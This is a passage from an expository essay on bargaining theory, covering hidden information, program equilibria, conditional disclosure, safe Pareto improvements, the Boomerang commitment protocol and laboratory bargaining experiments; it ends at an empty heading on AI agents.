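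The ROSE value also requires more knowledge than most bargainers have. Everyone must know the available actions, what each outcome is worth to each player and, in the simplest version, how much each would pay for it. Diffractor left open how to extend it to players with private information or different initial beliefs. If the players cannot pay each other, there may be several ROSE outcomes, and they would have to bargain over which to use. Diffractor suggested applying the method again to that dispute, since each round should leave less to argue about. A stubborn player could still hold up the deal over the small amount that remains.

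### Fairness when payoffs are hidden

To calculate a refusal probability, A needs to know how B values the possible outcomes, including how B feels about risk. If B's utility is the square root of the amount it gets, a fair share of 5 is worth as much to it as a 91 percent chance of 6. If A accepts a demand for 6 only 83 percent of the time, it refuses more often than it needs to. If B enjoys risk and its utility is the square of the amount, A would have to accept less than 69 percent of the time, and B would profit from demanding 6 if A accepted 83 percent of the time.

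Hidden costs cause a larger problem. In the earlier case, A and B divide 10, and going ahead costs B either 1 or 4, which only B knows. Suppose both sides think it is fair to split the net gain equally, which again gives B 5.5 if its cost is 1 and 7 if its cost is 4. B says its cost is 4 and demands 7.

If A believes this claim, it considers the demand fair and accepts. A low-cost B that lied then nets 6 instead of 4.5, and A gets 3 instead of 4.5. The refusal rule does not protect A here, because A refuses only demands it recognises as unfair. As Shlomi notes, any method that aims for Pareto-efficient bargains is vulnerable to agents that lie about their utility functions.

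Suppose A instead assumes that B has a low cost. To keep a low-cost B from gaining by demanding 7, A must accept that demand no more than 4.5/6, or 75 percent, of the time. This deters lying, but A now also refuses an honest high-cost B a quarter of the time, so each of them nets 2.25 on average instead of 3. The high-cost B still demands 7, because asking for 5.5 would net it only 1.5.

| A's response to a demand of 7 | If B's cost is 1 | If B's cost is 4 | A expects, if each cost is equally likely |
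|---|---|---|---|
| Always accepts | B demands 7 and nets 6; A gets 3 | B demands 7 and nets 3; A gets 3 | 3.00 |
| Accepts just under 75% of the time | B demands 5.5 and nets 4.5; A gets 4.5 | B demands 7 and nets 2.25; A gets 2.25 | 3.38 |

If A accepts more than 75 percent of the time, a low-cost B will lie, but any rate below 100 percent wastes some honest deals. A does better accepting 75 percent of the time than always accepting whenever it thinks the chance of a low cost is above 1/3. The rarer high-cost agents are, the more reason A has to refuse them a quarter of the time, so an honest agent with unusual preferences loses deals because others would lie. The random refusals destroy the same share of the deal as the silent wait in the example based on Admati and Perry, because a quarter is the smallest loss that keeps a low-cost B from imitating a high-cost one.

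Stepped concessions have the same weakness, since a step deters B only if it makes B worse off. Yudkowsky warns that A must allow for B's costs and other opportunities. A seller might offer a pushy buyer half as many paperclips at a lower price, thinking that the smaller quantity is a penalty. But if the buyer can get the same offer from another seller, it gets all the paperclips it wanted and pays less for them.

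A false claim can shift the ROSE value, though a costless button cannot. In the 3/1 game with money, suppose B claims that it would lose 1 from using A's plug, when it would really earn 1. If A moves first and chooses its own plug, B now appears willing to walk away, so A can extract only 2 instead of 3. The ROSE value falls to 1.5 for A and rises to 2.5 for B. They use B's plug, and B pays A 0.5. B gains 0.5 by lying, but the formula is meant to give B 2.5 if its claim is true.

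## Conditional commitments and verified disclosure

A false claim about costs works only if the other side cannot check it, and commitments clash when each side makes its own without regard to the other's. In principle, software could remove both problems. Two programs can read each other's code before either acts, so each can make a conditional commitment, whose content depends on what the other side has committed to or disclosed. People can do this more roughly, as when a country passes a climate law that binds it only if other countries pass similar laws.

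### Programs that read each other

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) recounts an example that Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2004. Two players in a prisoner's dilemma each submit a program to play for them, and each program can read the other's code. One such program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. With the earlier payoffs, if both players submit this program, they get 6 each. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither player gains by switching.

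This program defects against any program that differs from it by even a single space. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a more robust one in 2019. It cooperates outright with a small probability, such as 5 percent, and otherwise simulates the other program's response to it and copies the result. When two of these programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one level of the simulation cooperates outright, which takes 20 levels on average if the probability is 5 percent. Every level above copies that answer, so both programs cooperate. The program still defects 95 percent of the time against a program that always defects.

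Both designs require that each side can verify that the code it reads will control the other's behaviour. If one side in a prisoner's dilemma refuses to show its code, the other's program can defect, so the refusal gains nothing.

### Why the 3/1 game stays open

Adam Kalai and co-authors proved in 2010 that, roughly speaking, two players who can make conditional commitments can reach any feasible pair of payoffs in equilibrium if each gets at least what it could secure while the other was punishing it. The players use commitment devices that carry out an agreed plan if they recognise each other and punish otherwise.

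In the 3/1 game, the worst B can do to A is to play A's option a quarter of the time, which leaves A with 0.75 whatever A does. Every lottery between the two plugs gives each firm at least 1, so every lottery is an equilibrium outcome. Some wasteful outcomes are also equilibria, such as a lottery that leaves the firms without a deal half the time and gives each an average of 1. The programs still have to choose among the lotteries, a problem that does not arise in a prisoner's dilemma without lotteries.

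Suppose A writes a program for a lottery that chooses A's plug 70 percent of the time, and B writes one that chooses B's plug 70 percent of the time. Neither program is the one the other was written to cooperate with, so both punish, and each firm's expected payoff is 0.75. Copying does not help much either. If A's version of Oesterheld's program sometimes chooses A's plug unconditionally and B's sometimes chooses B's, and they have no shared source of randomness, they choose the same plug only about half the time.

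Programs that can adapt to each other may still clash. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes two AI assistants, A and B, that must agree on a meeting time, with payoffs of 3 and 1 as in the plug dispute. One sensible program yields if the other program always insists, and otherwise insists. This avoids a clash with programs that always insist and takes advantage of those that yield. But if A expects B to submit this program, A does best by submitting one that always insists.

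Suppose A thinks B's program is equally likely to be of this adaptable kind or to always insist. A expects 1.5 from always insisting and 1 from always yielding. If B has the same beliefs about A, both submit programs that always insist. Both then get 0, even though they can read each other's code perfectly, because neither program's choice depends on the other's code.

A could write a program that insists at first and lowers its demand if it sees a clash coming. B then has a reason to write a program that demands more from any program that does this. So even with conditional commitments, an agent has the incentive that DiGiovanni described, to keep its decision independent of the other side's. An agent can also do this by refusing to show any code. The other side's program can respond to the refusal but not to the choice it hides, so B can still get 3 if everyone expects it to insist.

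### Disclosing a cost in return for a promise

Conditional commitments can do more to address private information. In the earlier case, A and B divide 10, going ahead costs B either 1 or 4, and A makes a single demand. When there is a 0.8 chance that B's cost is 1, A demands 9, and B refuses if its cost is 4.

B could let an auditor verify its cost, but A would then demand everything above that cost, leaving B with no gain. If the audit costs B anything, B will not agree to it. Suppose instead that B's program releases the audited figure only if A's program guarantees B 0.5 more than its cost, whatever that cost is.

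| | Low-cost B nets | High-cost B nets | A expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| B discloses nothing | 0 | 0, no deal | 7.2 |
| B discloses without a promise | 0 | 0 | 8.4 |
| B discloses in return for the promise | 0.5 | 0.5 | 7.9 |

Both types of B gain from this arrangement. A gains too, because it no longer loses the deals with high-cost Bs. B's program reads A's promise before releasing the cost figure, so A cannot learn the cost and then raise its demand. If A refuses to promise, it learns nothing and still expects 7.2.

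The two sides can still disagree about how large the promised margin should be. Any margin below 1.2 leaves A better off than making its demand without the figure. B would like a margin close to 1.2 and A would like one close to 0, so they have a new bargaining problem over how to divide what the disclosure saves.

### The disclosure theorem

DiGiovanni and Clifton generalise this kind of arrangement. In their model, each player has a type that only it knows, and all players agree beforehand on how likely each combination of types is. After learning its type, each player submits a device that sets the player's action and determines which other players will learn the type. Both can depend on the other players' devices. The device can withhold the type but cannot misreport it. The players also share a random signal, which lets them carry out lotteries.

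Their main theorem is that an equilibrium can produce any payoffs that the players could feasibly achieve together and that give every type at least what it could expect while the others were punishing it. In such an equilibrium, the players' devices disclose their types to each other and carry out the agreed plan. If one player submits a different device, the others punish that player and disclose nothing. They need to keep their types hidden because the punishment may work only if the player being punished doesn't know which types it faces.

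In an earlier theorem, from 2013, Françoise Forges showed that devices that cannot verify types can achieve only payoffs under which no type would gain by posing as another. Verified disclosure removes this restriction, along with the loss that Myerson and Satterthwaite proved unavoidable. The seller with a value of 0.4 and the buyer with a value of 0.6, who missed a deal under the best ordinary procedure, can now disclose their values and trade at 0.5.

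Unconditional disclosure is sometimes enough. If A and B have already agreed to split the net gain equally, a high-cost B will show its accounts to get its 7, and A can treat any B that stays silent as low-cost. Economists call this unravelling, because each type that discloses makes silence look worse for the rest.

DiGiovanni and Clifton use a war example to show how unravelling can fail. In a version with illustrative numbers, two countries, A and B, dispute territory worth 100, and fighting would lower each country's payoff by 10. B wins a war with probability 0.7 if its army is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, so a strong B expects a payoff of 60 from fighting and a weak B expects 20. A thinks there is a 0.8 chance that B is weak, so it does best by demanding 80, which a weak B accepts but a strong B rejects by going to war.

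A strong B could invite inspectors to prove its strength, but they would also discover which of two sites is B's weak point. In a sneak attack on the weak site, A would gain 10 and B would lose 20. If A attacked the other site, A would lose 15. A would therefore attack only if inspectors had identified the weak site. A strong B that allowed the inspection would get 60 from the settlement and then lose 20 in the attack, so it prefers to keep the inspectors out and fight.

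With a conditional device, B admits the inspectors only if A has bound itself not to exploit the weak point and to demand no more than 35 from a strong B. A strong B then gets 65 instead of 60, and A gets 35 instead of 20. A weak B cannot pass the inspection, so A can keep demanding 80 from any B that refuses inspection.

### What the disclosure devices would need

DiGiovanni and Clifton also describe programs that could serve as these devices. Like Oesterheld's, the programs simulate each other, and they cooperate with any program that would disclose and cooperate in return. The shared random signal ensures that copies of the program stop simulating at the same time. A player can still gain slightly by submitting a different program. The gain is at most about 0.2 if the programs stop simulating with probability 0.01 at each level and the largest possible payoff is 10.

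Each side would have to verify the other's commitment and the facts the other discloses. Checking a commitment can reveal secrets, since an agent's code may contain its private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the code for the agent's strategy separate from the code that holds its secrets. Alternatively, copies of the agents could inspect each other inside a sealed computing environment and report only what their devices agreed to release. The environment would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything else.

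The two researchers acknowledged in 2023 that neither human institutions nor AI systems were transparent enough for this. They added that AI systems trained by different developers might be unable to understand each other's commitments unless the developers coordinated. Because the theorem allows many outcomes, agents would still need a way to settle on one.

### Making a clash cheaper

Another approach is to accept that demands will sometimes clash and try to make the clashes less harmful. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves every side at least as well off as it would have been without the change, however the original bargaining would have turned out. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the idea for people who send representatives to bargain for them. The people trust their representatives' skill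 but can't predict the outcome. They can agree to restrict the representatives' options and to tell them to value outcomes differently than the people themselves do.

Suppose two countries each send a delegate to play the commit-or-wait game. If one delegate insists and the other waits, the first delegate's country gets 3 and the other gets 1. If both wait, each country gets 2. If both insist, the countries go to war and each gets −6. The countries could agree that if their delegates' demands clash, they will boycott each other's goods instead of going to war, so that each loses only 1.

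This makes things worse if the delegates know that a clash now costs less, because they insist more often. If they play the mixed equilibrium, the results are:

| If both insist | Each insists with probability | Chance of a clash | Each country expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | 1/8 | 1/64 | 1.88 |
| A boycott, and the delegates treat it as a boycott | 1/3 | 1/9 | 1.67 |
| A boycott, and the delegates treat it as war | 1/8 | 1/64 | 1.95 |

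The last row is a safe Pareto improvement. The countries tell their delegates to value a boycott at −6, the same as a war. The delegates then face the same choice as before and make the same demands, but their countries lose 1 instead of 6 in a clash. Neither country would be worse off than under the original arrangement even if the delegates didn't play the mixed equilibrium, for example if they insisted half the time or one of them always yielded.

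This guarantee assumes that the delegates behave the same way in two games that look the same to them. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states this assumption formally for games that have the same structure once the players have removed any option that is always worse than another.

A fair coin toss is not a safe Pareto improvement on the 3/1 game. It gives each side an average of 2, but one of them might have got 3. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) similarly compares a game of chicken with a game in which both players receive $5. Which one is better depends on how they would have played chicken. Identifying a safe improvement doesn't require knowing this, because each possible outcome of the original game is matched with an outcome of the new game that is at least as good for both players.

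Each country has to verify that the other's delegate is following the instructions and that the other country will stick to a boycott after a clash. Otherwise, B could secretly tell its delegate that a clash would do B little harm, and the delegate would insist more often. If either country refuses the arrangement, a clash still leads to war.

### Why an agent might decline

An agent may refuse a safe Pareto improvement because the other side might bargain harder once a clash is less harmful. Clippy refused stepped concessions for the same reason. Suppose A's delegate always insists, and A thinks B's delegate will yield 90 percent of the time if a clash means war. A should decline the boycott agreement if it expects the agreement to reduce B's chance of yielding to below 77.5 percent.

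DiGiovanni and colleagues examine when agents would accept. They consider programs that can renegotiate, each containing an ordinary bargaining program as its default. Each program first works out what would happen if both sides played their defaults. If the defaults would clash and both sides have named the same improvement on that outcome, the programs carry out the improvement. Otherwise, they play their defaults.

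The researchers prove that adding renegotiation to player A's program never lowers A's expected payoff if A is certain that the other side will not punish it for being willing to renegotiate. If the two sides have not named the same improvement, the other program treats A's program as it would have without renegotiation, and A loses nothing. If they have, A does at least as well as before.

This proof depends mainly on the assumption about punishment. DiGiovanni and colleagues find it implausible that an agent would treat a program worse merely because it can renegotiate. A's program could also protect itself by refusing to renegotiate unless B makes the same demands it would have made against A's default. If B demanded more because A was willing to renegotiate, B would then lose the benefit of renegotiation.

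The two sides must also agree on which improvement to make. Oesterheld and Conitzer called this the safe Pareto improvement (SPI) selection problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve it by letting each program name a set of acceptable outcomes. After a clash over the plugs, A's program might accept A's plug and any outcome that gives A at most 3 and B at most 1. B's program might accept B's plug and any outcome that gives B at most 3 and A at most 1. The best outcome in both sets gives each firm 1. A keeps its chance of a better deal, because it would have got 3 if B's program had also accepted A's plug.

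The researchers prove that when each program's sets can depend on the other program's sets, agents have no reason to refuse a guaranteed minimum, which is each agent's payoff from the efficient outcome it likes least (1 in the 3/1 game). This again requires each agent to believe that the other side will not punish it for accepting the minimum. They also show that more rounds of renegotiation may add almost nothing to this minimum. Each agent may expect the other to concede nearly everything in the end, so each offers only tiny improvements until the rounds run out.

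A guaranteed minimum could still encourage tougher demands. In the original commit-or-wait game, where a clash leaves both sides with 0, each agent expects 1.5 in the mixed equilibrium. If agents can count on getting 1 after a clash, committing is never worse than waiting, and it is better whenever the other side might wait. Both may then commit and get 1 each, less than the 1.5 they expected without the guarantee. The theorem does not rule this out, because it compares a program with and without a willingness to renegotiate while holding the agent's beliefs about the other side fixed. The delegates in the boycott example do not become tougher, because they have to treat the mild clash as a severe one.

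### What the 2026 agenda leaves unsolved

In April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies worst-case risks from advanced AI, published *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026). DiGiovanni argues that safe Pareto improvements can make conflict between AI systems less damaging without shifting bargaining power or requiring agreement on what is fair. But he warns that AI systems might not adopt them. An AI or its human overseer might lock in a commitment that rules them out, or do something that removes the other side's reason to agree. The agenda proposes work on both risks, including tests for AI systems, but does not claim to have solved either.

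DiGiovanni and colleagues also leave open which realistic conditions would violate their assumptions about punishment. In their model, both sides have full information about payoffs and submit programs at the same time. If one side moved first, its willingness to renegotiate could reveal private information, such as a fear of a clash. The researchers don't settle when agents would use safe Pareto improvements in that case, or how to apply the theory to the design of real AI systems.

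AI systems could clash in the same way as Schelling's letter writers. In an example from *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, two systems each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of a disputed resource before either can verify what the other has done.

### The Boomerang protocol

The Boomerang protocol would give agents time to notice a clash before their commitments bind them. It needs a shared registry, such as the Ethereum blockchain or a powerful international body, that records when each agent publishes a commitment. Each commitment stays tentative for a fixed period, such as one minute, which its owner cannot shorten.

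Before the minute ends, the agent sends the registry a sealed decision to keep or withdraw its commitment. The seal is cryptographic, so the agent cannot change the decision, and nobody else can read it until the agent opens it after the minute ends. An agent may make its decision depend on another agent's only if its own commitment becomes final after the other's.

Suppose A publishes a commitment to its own plug, and a second later B, which has not yet seen A's commitment, publishes a commitment to B's plug. Both then notice the clash. Because B committed second, it may send the decision "withdraw if A keeps its commitment". This gives B 1 if A keeps its commitment and 3 if A withdraws. An unconditional decision to keep would give B 0 if A keeps its commitment and 3 if A withdraws. B therefore has no reason to keep its commitment unconditionally, and A, which can work this out, keeps its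 own commitment and gets 3.

Seals matter because they stop B from proving to A within the minute that it will keep its commitment. If B could prove this, A would have to withdraw, and the two would race to provide the proof first. The protocol therefore lets anyone who learns a decision early cancel the commitment it belongs to, so A could cancel B's commitment if B revealed its decision.

A delay could just move the race to the end of the minute, so the protocol's author designed the rules so that there is only one race, at the beginning, after which speed no longer matters. The fixed period prevents a race to make commitments final, and the seals prevent a race to announce decisions. An agent might still hint that it will hold firm by sending its sealed decision immediately, so the author suggests accepting decisions only after part of the minute has passed.

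The protocol still leaves an opening race. If the two firms are equally fast, each is equally likely to win and gets 2 on average. If A is always faster, A always gets 3. Agents therefore still have a reason to commit before thinking carefully, although the protocol makes the result less harmful.

They can also use the minute to improve on a hasty commitment. In the author's example, two drivers play chicken. The driver who stays on course gains 10, and the one who swerves damages a car and loses 20. The second driver to commit offers to admit defeat publicly and pay the other driver 1 if both stop. This gives the first driver 11 instead of 10 and the second −1 instead of −20.

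An extra rule makes the offer safe to accept by letting the first driver withdraw on the condition that the second carries out the new promise. But the first driver may reject the offer in the hope of a better one, and time may run out. The author proposes a cut-off for new offers so that both sides know which offer is the last. This limits the haggling at the end, but someone may still reject a final offer.

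B could also get around the rules by publicly announcing that it will hold firm and paying a trusted agent to seal and submit that decision, which would make the announcement believable without revealing the seal. Or B might hold firm at a loss to build a reputation for later disputes. The author leaves both problems open. Making all agents anonymous would prevent them from building reputations for ruthlessness, but it would also prevent good reputations.

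The registry must reliably establish when each agent published its commitment, check every opened decision against its seal, and enforce the result. It must also be more convincing or convenient than other ways to commit. If A uses the protocol and B binds itself irrevocably elsewhere, A can still withdraw when it finds out, but then A gets 1 and B gets 3. If both bind themselves elsewhere, they may clash as before.

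The author considers this the hardest part of the proposal. Agents might use the registry because everyone else does, or because they would face penalties for committing elsewhere, though each would prefer to leave the burden of imposing those penalties to others. The author suggests that it may be better to introduce the protocol early, while agents do not yet know which of them would be best at committing ruthlessly, because an agent that already has that advantage has a reason to oppose the rules.

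## What people and AI systems do in such standoffs

Experimenters can test parts of this theory because they choose the payoffs and decide who knows them. But the predictions of Nash's solution also depend on the players' attitudes to risk, which experimenters don't control. Alvin Roth and his colleagues got around this by having people bargain over lottery tickets. Two players divide 100 tickets, and each ticket gives its holder a 1 percent chance of winning that player's own prize. A player with 60 tickets has a 60 percent chance of winning the prize and otherwise gets nothing. Because each player has only two possible outcomes, attitudes to risk make no difference, and the number of tickets can stand for the player's utility.

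Nash's formula then predicts an even split of the tickets. The size of the prizes should not matter, because multiplying one player's payoffs by four leaves the solution unchanged. Knowing each other's prizes should not matter either, because the players already know how many tickets each would get.

### Two ideas of a fair split

Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, tested this by giving one player a $20 prize and the other a $5 prize. All players knew their own prize. In some pairs neither player knew the other's prize, in some only one did, and in some both did. The experiment also varied whether players knew what their opponent knew, which made eight conditions. Players exchanged messages and proposals at separate terminals, and pairs that hadn't agreed by the deadline got nothing.

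*Laboratory Experimentation in Economics* (Roth, 1986) describes bargaining in which two players split the chance of winning, with a prize of $20 for one and $5 for the other. An even split is worth $10 on average to the $20 player and $2.50 to the $5 player. A split that gives the $20 player 20% and the $5 player 80% is worth $4 to each. When the $5 player did not know about the $20 prize, agreements clustered around the even split. When the $5 player knew, a second cluster appeared at 20–80.

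An experiment published by Roth, Malouf and Murnighan in 1981 suggests that this happened because people have ideas about what is fair when money is involved. The prizes were chips that players could later exchange for money. Some players knew how many chips the other could win but not what those chips were worth. This game has the same structure as one in which players know each other's money prizes, so standard game theory predicts the same behaviour in both. But players who knew only the chip prizes split the tickets evenly, however many chips each could win. Crawford (2013), in *Behavioural Economics*, concludes that players used shared ideas of fairness to coordinate. They tried to equalise money if they knew enough to do so, and otherwise they equalised tickets.

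The players were not simply trying to be fair, though. In one of Roth and Murnighan's conditions, the $5 player knew that the $20 player knew both prizes, but the $20 player usually refused to reveal the larger one. Many $5 players wrote that they suspected unfair treatment, yet most of them still settled for an even split. When $5 players knew both prizes, the average agreement moved more than halfway from an even split towards 20–80. A $20 player who kept the secret therefore got over 15 more tickets in a typical agreement. This resembles an information rent, except that under Nash's theory the hidden prize does not affect how many tickets the other side should accept. It matters only because knowing it would give the $5 player an argument for a different split.

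### When the two standards clash

Crawford reports that in three experiments by Roth's group, 8 to 33 percent of pairs failed to agree, depending on the condition. Disagreement was most common when both players knew enough to apply more than one standard of fairness, or when they were unsure what the other knew.

A small game shows how two standards can produce failures at about this rate. Suppose each player demands either the even split or the 20–80 split, and both get what they demand unless the demands total more than 100 tickets. Each cell lists the $20 player's tickets first.

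| | $5 player demands 80 | $5 player demands 50 |
|---|---|---|
| **$20 player demands 50** | 0, 0 | 50, 50 |
| **$20 player demands 20** | 20, 80 | 20, 50 |

Each player prefers to insist if the other will yield. In the mixed equilibrium, the $20 player insists with probability 3/8 and the $5 player with probability 3/5, so they fail to agree 22.5 percent of the time. Roth proposed an explanation of this kind in 1985. According to Crawford, it gave disagreement rates close to those in the experiments, but a later, more comprehensive experiment cast doubt on it.

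In this equilibrium the $5 player expects 50 tickets, the same as if the even split were the only standard. Roth found a similar result in the conditions where players were unsure what their opponents knew. The $5 players who knew both prizes got better terms when they reached a deal, but they reached fewer deals, so on average they earned no more than $5 players who knew only their own prize. The $20 players did worse when their opponents knew about the larger prize.

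The highest rate of disagreement, 33 percent, came when the $5 player knew both prizes and the $20 player knew only their own, but the $5 player didn't know that the $20 player lacked this information. If the $20 player doubted that the other prize was only $5, the $5 player could not tell whether the doubt was sincere or a bargaining tactic, so the two could fail to reach a deal even when it was sincere.

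These failures happened even though both players knew how many tickets were available and what each would get without a deal. Like the two AI systems in Kokotajlo's example, the players could each defend a different standard. But they could change their demands until the deadline, and most of them agreed.

### Giving way because the other side expects it

If several outcomes are equilibria, a player's record may determine which one people expect. *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (Roth and Schoumaker, 1982) illustrates this with a thought experiment. A man bargains many times over a sum of money. His opponents secretly work for the experimenter and always let him have 80 percent. He then meets a new opponent who knows about his past success. After any discussion, each writes down a final demand, and both get nothing if the demands are incompatible.

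The new opponent can safely ask for 20 percent. Asking for 50 percent is better only if there is more than a 40 percent chance that the man will ask for 50 percent or less. The man has good reason to ask for 80 percent, since everyone he has met has accepted it. He has not bound himself to this demand and could lower it without penalty, but his expectation that the opponent will accept it can still make the opponent give way.

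Roth and Schoumaker manipulated players' expectations in an experiment and found that different sets of expectations could sustain themselves. Players with different expectations got different payoffs from the same kind of game. This supports the idea that one side may yield only because both sides expect it to, as in the plug dispute with no last turn. It also means that a player can benefit from a reputation for winning even if nobody believes the player is a committed type.

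Expectations do not always lead to quick agreement. In *Bargaining and the Joint-Cost Theory of Strikes*, Sopher (1990) had people bargain over a sum that shrank each period. They often failed to agree at once, although Rubinstein's account predicts that they would because both players had complete information. These failures did not disappear as the experiment went on. Sopher was testing the idea that the frequency of strikes depends on how much another period of striking costs, and found some support for it.

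### When only one side knows the size of the pie

Private information gives bargainers a further reason to fail. In the earlier example where B's cost was 1 or 4, A's threshold of 2/3 for demanding 9 was the ratio of the smaller gain from a deal, 6, to the larger, 9. A similar rule applies whenever one player knows the size of a pie and the other knows only that it is either small or large. Some disagreement is efficient, given the informed player's incentive to lie, if

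small pie / large pie < probability of the large pie.

For this purpose, each type of informed player counts as a separate person. If the inequality is reversed, efficient bargainers should always agree.

Forsythe, Kennan and Sopher (1991), in *An Experimental Analysis of Strikes in Bargaining Games with One-Sided Private Information*, let players communicate freely and compared games in which the inequality held with games in which it did not. They found that the inequality was very helpful in explaining when disagreements occurred, and that people differed widely in their altruism and their attitudes to risk. These differences may help explain the disagreements in games like Sopher's, since two people who know the size of the pie may still not know what offer the other would find insulting.

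Camerer, Nave and Smith (2019), in *Dynamic Unstructured Bargaining with Private Information*, extended the experiment to six possible pie sizes. They recruited 110 people for sessions at two Californian universities. The pie was equally likely to be any whole number of dollars from $1 to $6. Half of the players always knew its size, and the other half never did. In each of 120 rounds, each player was randomly matched with a new partner from the other half, and the pair had ten seconds to agree on how much the uninformed player would get.

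Each player moved a marker along a scale to show an offer or a demand, and could change it at any time. If the two markers matched for a second and a half, the pair had a deal. If time ran out first, both got nothing. The players could not talk or commit to a position.

With six pies, disagreement over a pie is efficient only if the ratio of its size to the next larger size is less than the chance that a pie is at least the larger size, given that it is at least the smaller. This holds for the $1 pie, where 1/2 is less than 5/6, and for the $2 pie, where 2/3 is less than 4/5. For the $3 pie, the ratio and the chance are equal. For larger pies, efficient bargainers should always reach a deal.

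Camerer and colleagues derived two equilibria that combine this logic with people's liking for equal splits. In the first, which puts equality before efficiency, the players split the pie equally whenever they agree. This works only if they fail to agree more often on smaller pies, since otherwise the informed player would gain by understating the pie. For example, an informed player with a $6 pie could claim it is $5, give up $2.50 instead of $3 and keep $3.50. If a $5 pie leads to a deal only six times in seven, the lie earns $3 on average, the same as telling the truth. In the second equilibrium, which puts efficiency first, the players always agree on pies of $4 or more, but the uninformed player gets only $2 from each.

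| Pie | $1 | $2 | $3 | $4 | $5 | $6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deals predicted if equality comes first | 29% | 43% | 57% | 71% | 86% | 100% |
| Deals predicted if efficiency comes first | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Actual deals | 42% | 48% | 54% | 69% | 73% | 81% |
| Uninformed player's average share of a deal | $0.63 | $1.05 | $1.44 | $1.77 | $1.93 | $2.13 |

Deals became more common as the pie grew, which the theory predicts. The amount the uninformed player received also rose, but much more slowly than the pie. With pies up to $4, an equal split was the most common result. With larger pies, the uninformed player most often received $2 (31 percent of deals), and another 19 percent of deals were equal splits. So the players did not settle on one way of trading off equality against efficiency.

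Theory and behaviour differed most for the $6 pie. Neither equilibrium allows any failures at that size, but the players failed to agree 19 percent of the time. Across all rounds, they lost an average of $1.13 out of an average pie of $3.50. Some of this may be due to the time limit. More than half the deals came in the last two seconds, and players had to match their markers by 8.5 seconds to complete a deal.

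Judging by the averages, informed players with a $3 pie could have gained by bargaining as if it were smaller, but those with a $6 pie, the largest, could not. Counting failures as zero, players with a $6 pie earned about $3.13 a round. They would have earned $2.97 if they had paid the average price of a $5 deal and failed as often as players with a $5 pie. Players with a $3 pie earned only $0.84, and could have earned $0.94 by bargaining like those with $2. Failures were common enough to discourage lying about a $6 pie, but the deal rate rose too little between $2 and $3 to discourage lying about a $3 pie.

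Pairs with larger pies also tended to agree sooner, as one would expect if waiting helps to show that there is little to share, as it does in Admati and Perry's model. But in this experiment waiting did not reduce payoffs before the deadline, so players could convince the other side by waiting only because it raised the risk of running out of time. During a round, informed players gradually raised their offers and uninformed players lowered their demands. Camerer and colleagues trained a statistical model on both sides' behavior early in each round, and it predicted failures about as accurately as a model given the size of the pie. A model given both kinds of data was more accurate than either.

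These results come from bargaining without words. Camerer and colleagues report that when both sides have private information and can talk face to face or send messages, they typically reach agreement more often than theory predicts. When each side can make only one offer, agreement is less common and the theory's main predictions hold surprisingly well. A model with a rigid procedure may therefore be a poor guide to how much is lost when people can talk.

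### Hidden strength

The theory also assumes that people draw the right conclusions from what others do. *The Compromise Game* (Carrillo and Palfrey, 2008) tested this in a game where drawing the right conclusions always leads to conflict. Each player privately learns their own strength, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and chooses to fight or retreat. If either fights, the stronger player gets 1 and the weaker gets 0. If both retreat, each gets a compromise payoff of 0.50 in some sessions and 0.39 in others.

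Conflict is the only stable outcome, whatever the players' strengths, even though it may seem sensible for weak players to retreat and strong ones to fight. A player's choice matters only if the other retreats, since otherwise there is a conflict anyway. Suppose everyone with a strength below 50 retreats, and a compromise is worth 0.50. An opponent who retreats must be below 50, so a player with a strength of 40 would win a fight with probability 0.8 and should choose to fight. The best reply is to fight with any strength above 25. If everyone did that, the best reply would be to fight above 12.5, and so on. Carrillo and Palfrey proved that the same result holds for any payoffs in which winning is better than compromise and compromise is better than losing.

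Fifty-six Princeton students each played 40 rounds of the game against changing opponents. In half the rounds, the two players chose at the same time. In the other half, one chose first, and if that player retreated, the other saw this before choosing. Almost all the students' choices fitted a simple rule of fighting above some threshold and retreating below it. The last column gives the threshold that would have earned the most against the other students' actual behaviour.

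| Player | Compromise payoff | Chose to fight | Median threshold | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at once | 0.39 | 66% | 37.5 | 17 |
| Both at once | 0.50 | 57% | 45.5 | 26 |
| First mover | 0.39 | 59% | 42.5 | 15 |
| First mover | 0.50 | 54% | 42.0 | 18 |
| Second mover, after a retreat | 0.39 | 64% | 36.0 | 18 |
| Second mover, after a retreat | 0.50 | 57% | 38.0 | 26 |

The students chose to fight much less often than the predicted 100 percent of the time. Peace was still uncommon, because a conflict started if even one player fought. Even in the most peaceful sessions, both players retreated only about a quarter of the time.

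Concern for fairness does not explain the retreats well. When a compromise is worth 0.39, fighting gives each player 0.5 on average before they learn their strengths, so always fighting is fair and more profitable than compromising. Many students retreated anyway. Carrillo and Palfrey looked instead at models of limited reasoning, including one in which players don't fully consider what an opponent's choice reveals about the opponent's strength. A player who ignored this completely would treat a retreating opponent as average, and would fight with a strength above 50 when a compromise was worth 0.50 and above 39 when it was worth 0.39. The students' median thresholds when both players chose at once were 45.5 and 37.5. The model that fit best combined this idea with some randomness in people's choices.

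Second movers had seen their opponent retreat, so they did not have to imagine it. They set somewhat lower thresholds than first movers, but still well above the best thresholds. Players also showed little consistent sign of learning. When both players chose at once and a compromise was worth 0.39, the rate of fighting rose from 61 percent in the first ten rounds to 70 percent in the last ten. When a compromise was worth 0.50, the rate hardly changed.

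In the compromise game, unlike the plug dispute, the stronger player always gains from a conflict, so the game is better evidence about how people interpret each other's choices than about why they pass up a deal that would benefit both. If people make the same mistake in a standoff, they will learn too little from each refusal. In a war of attrition, they would then take longer than Abreu and Gul's model predicts to become convinced that the other side will never give in. Carrillo and Palfrey did not test this, and their players made only one choice per round.

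### AI agents that learn to commit

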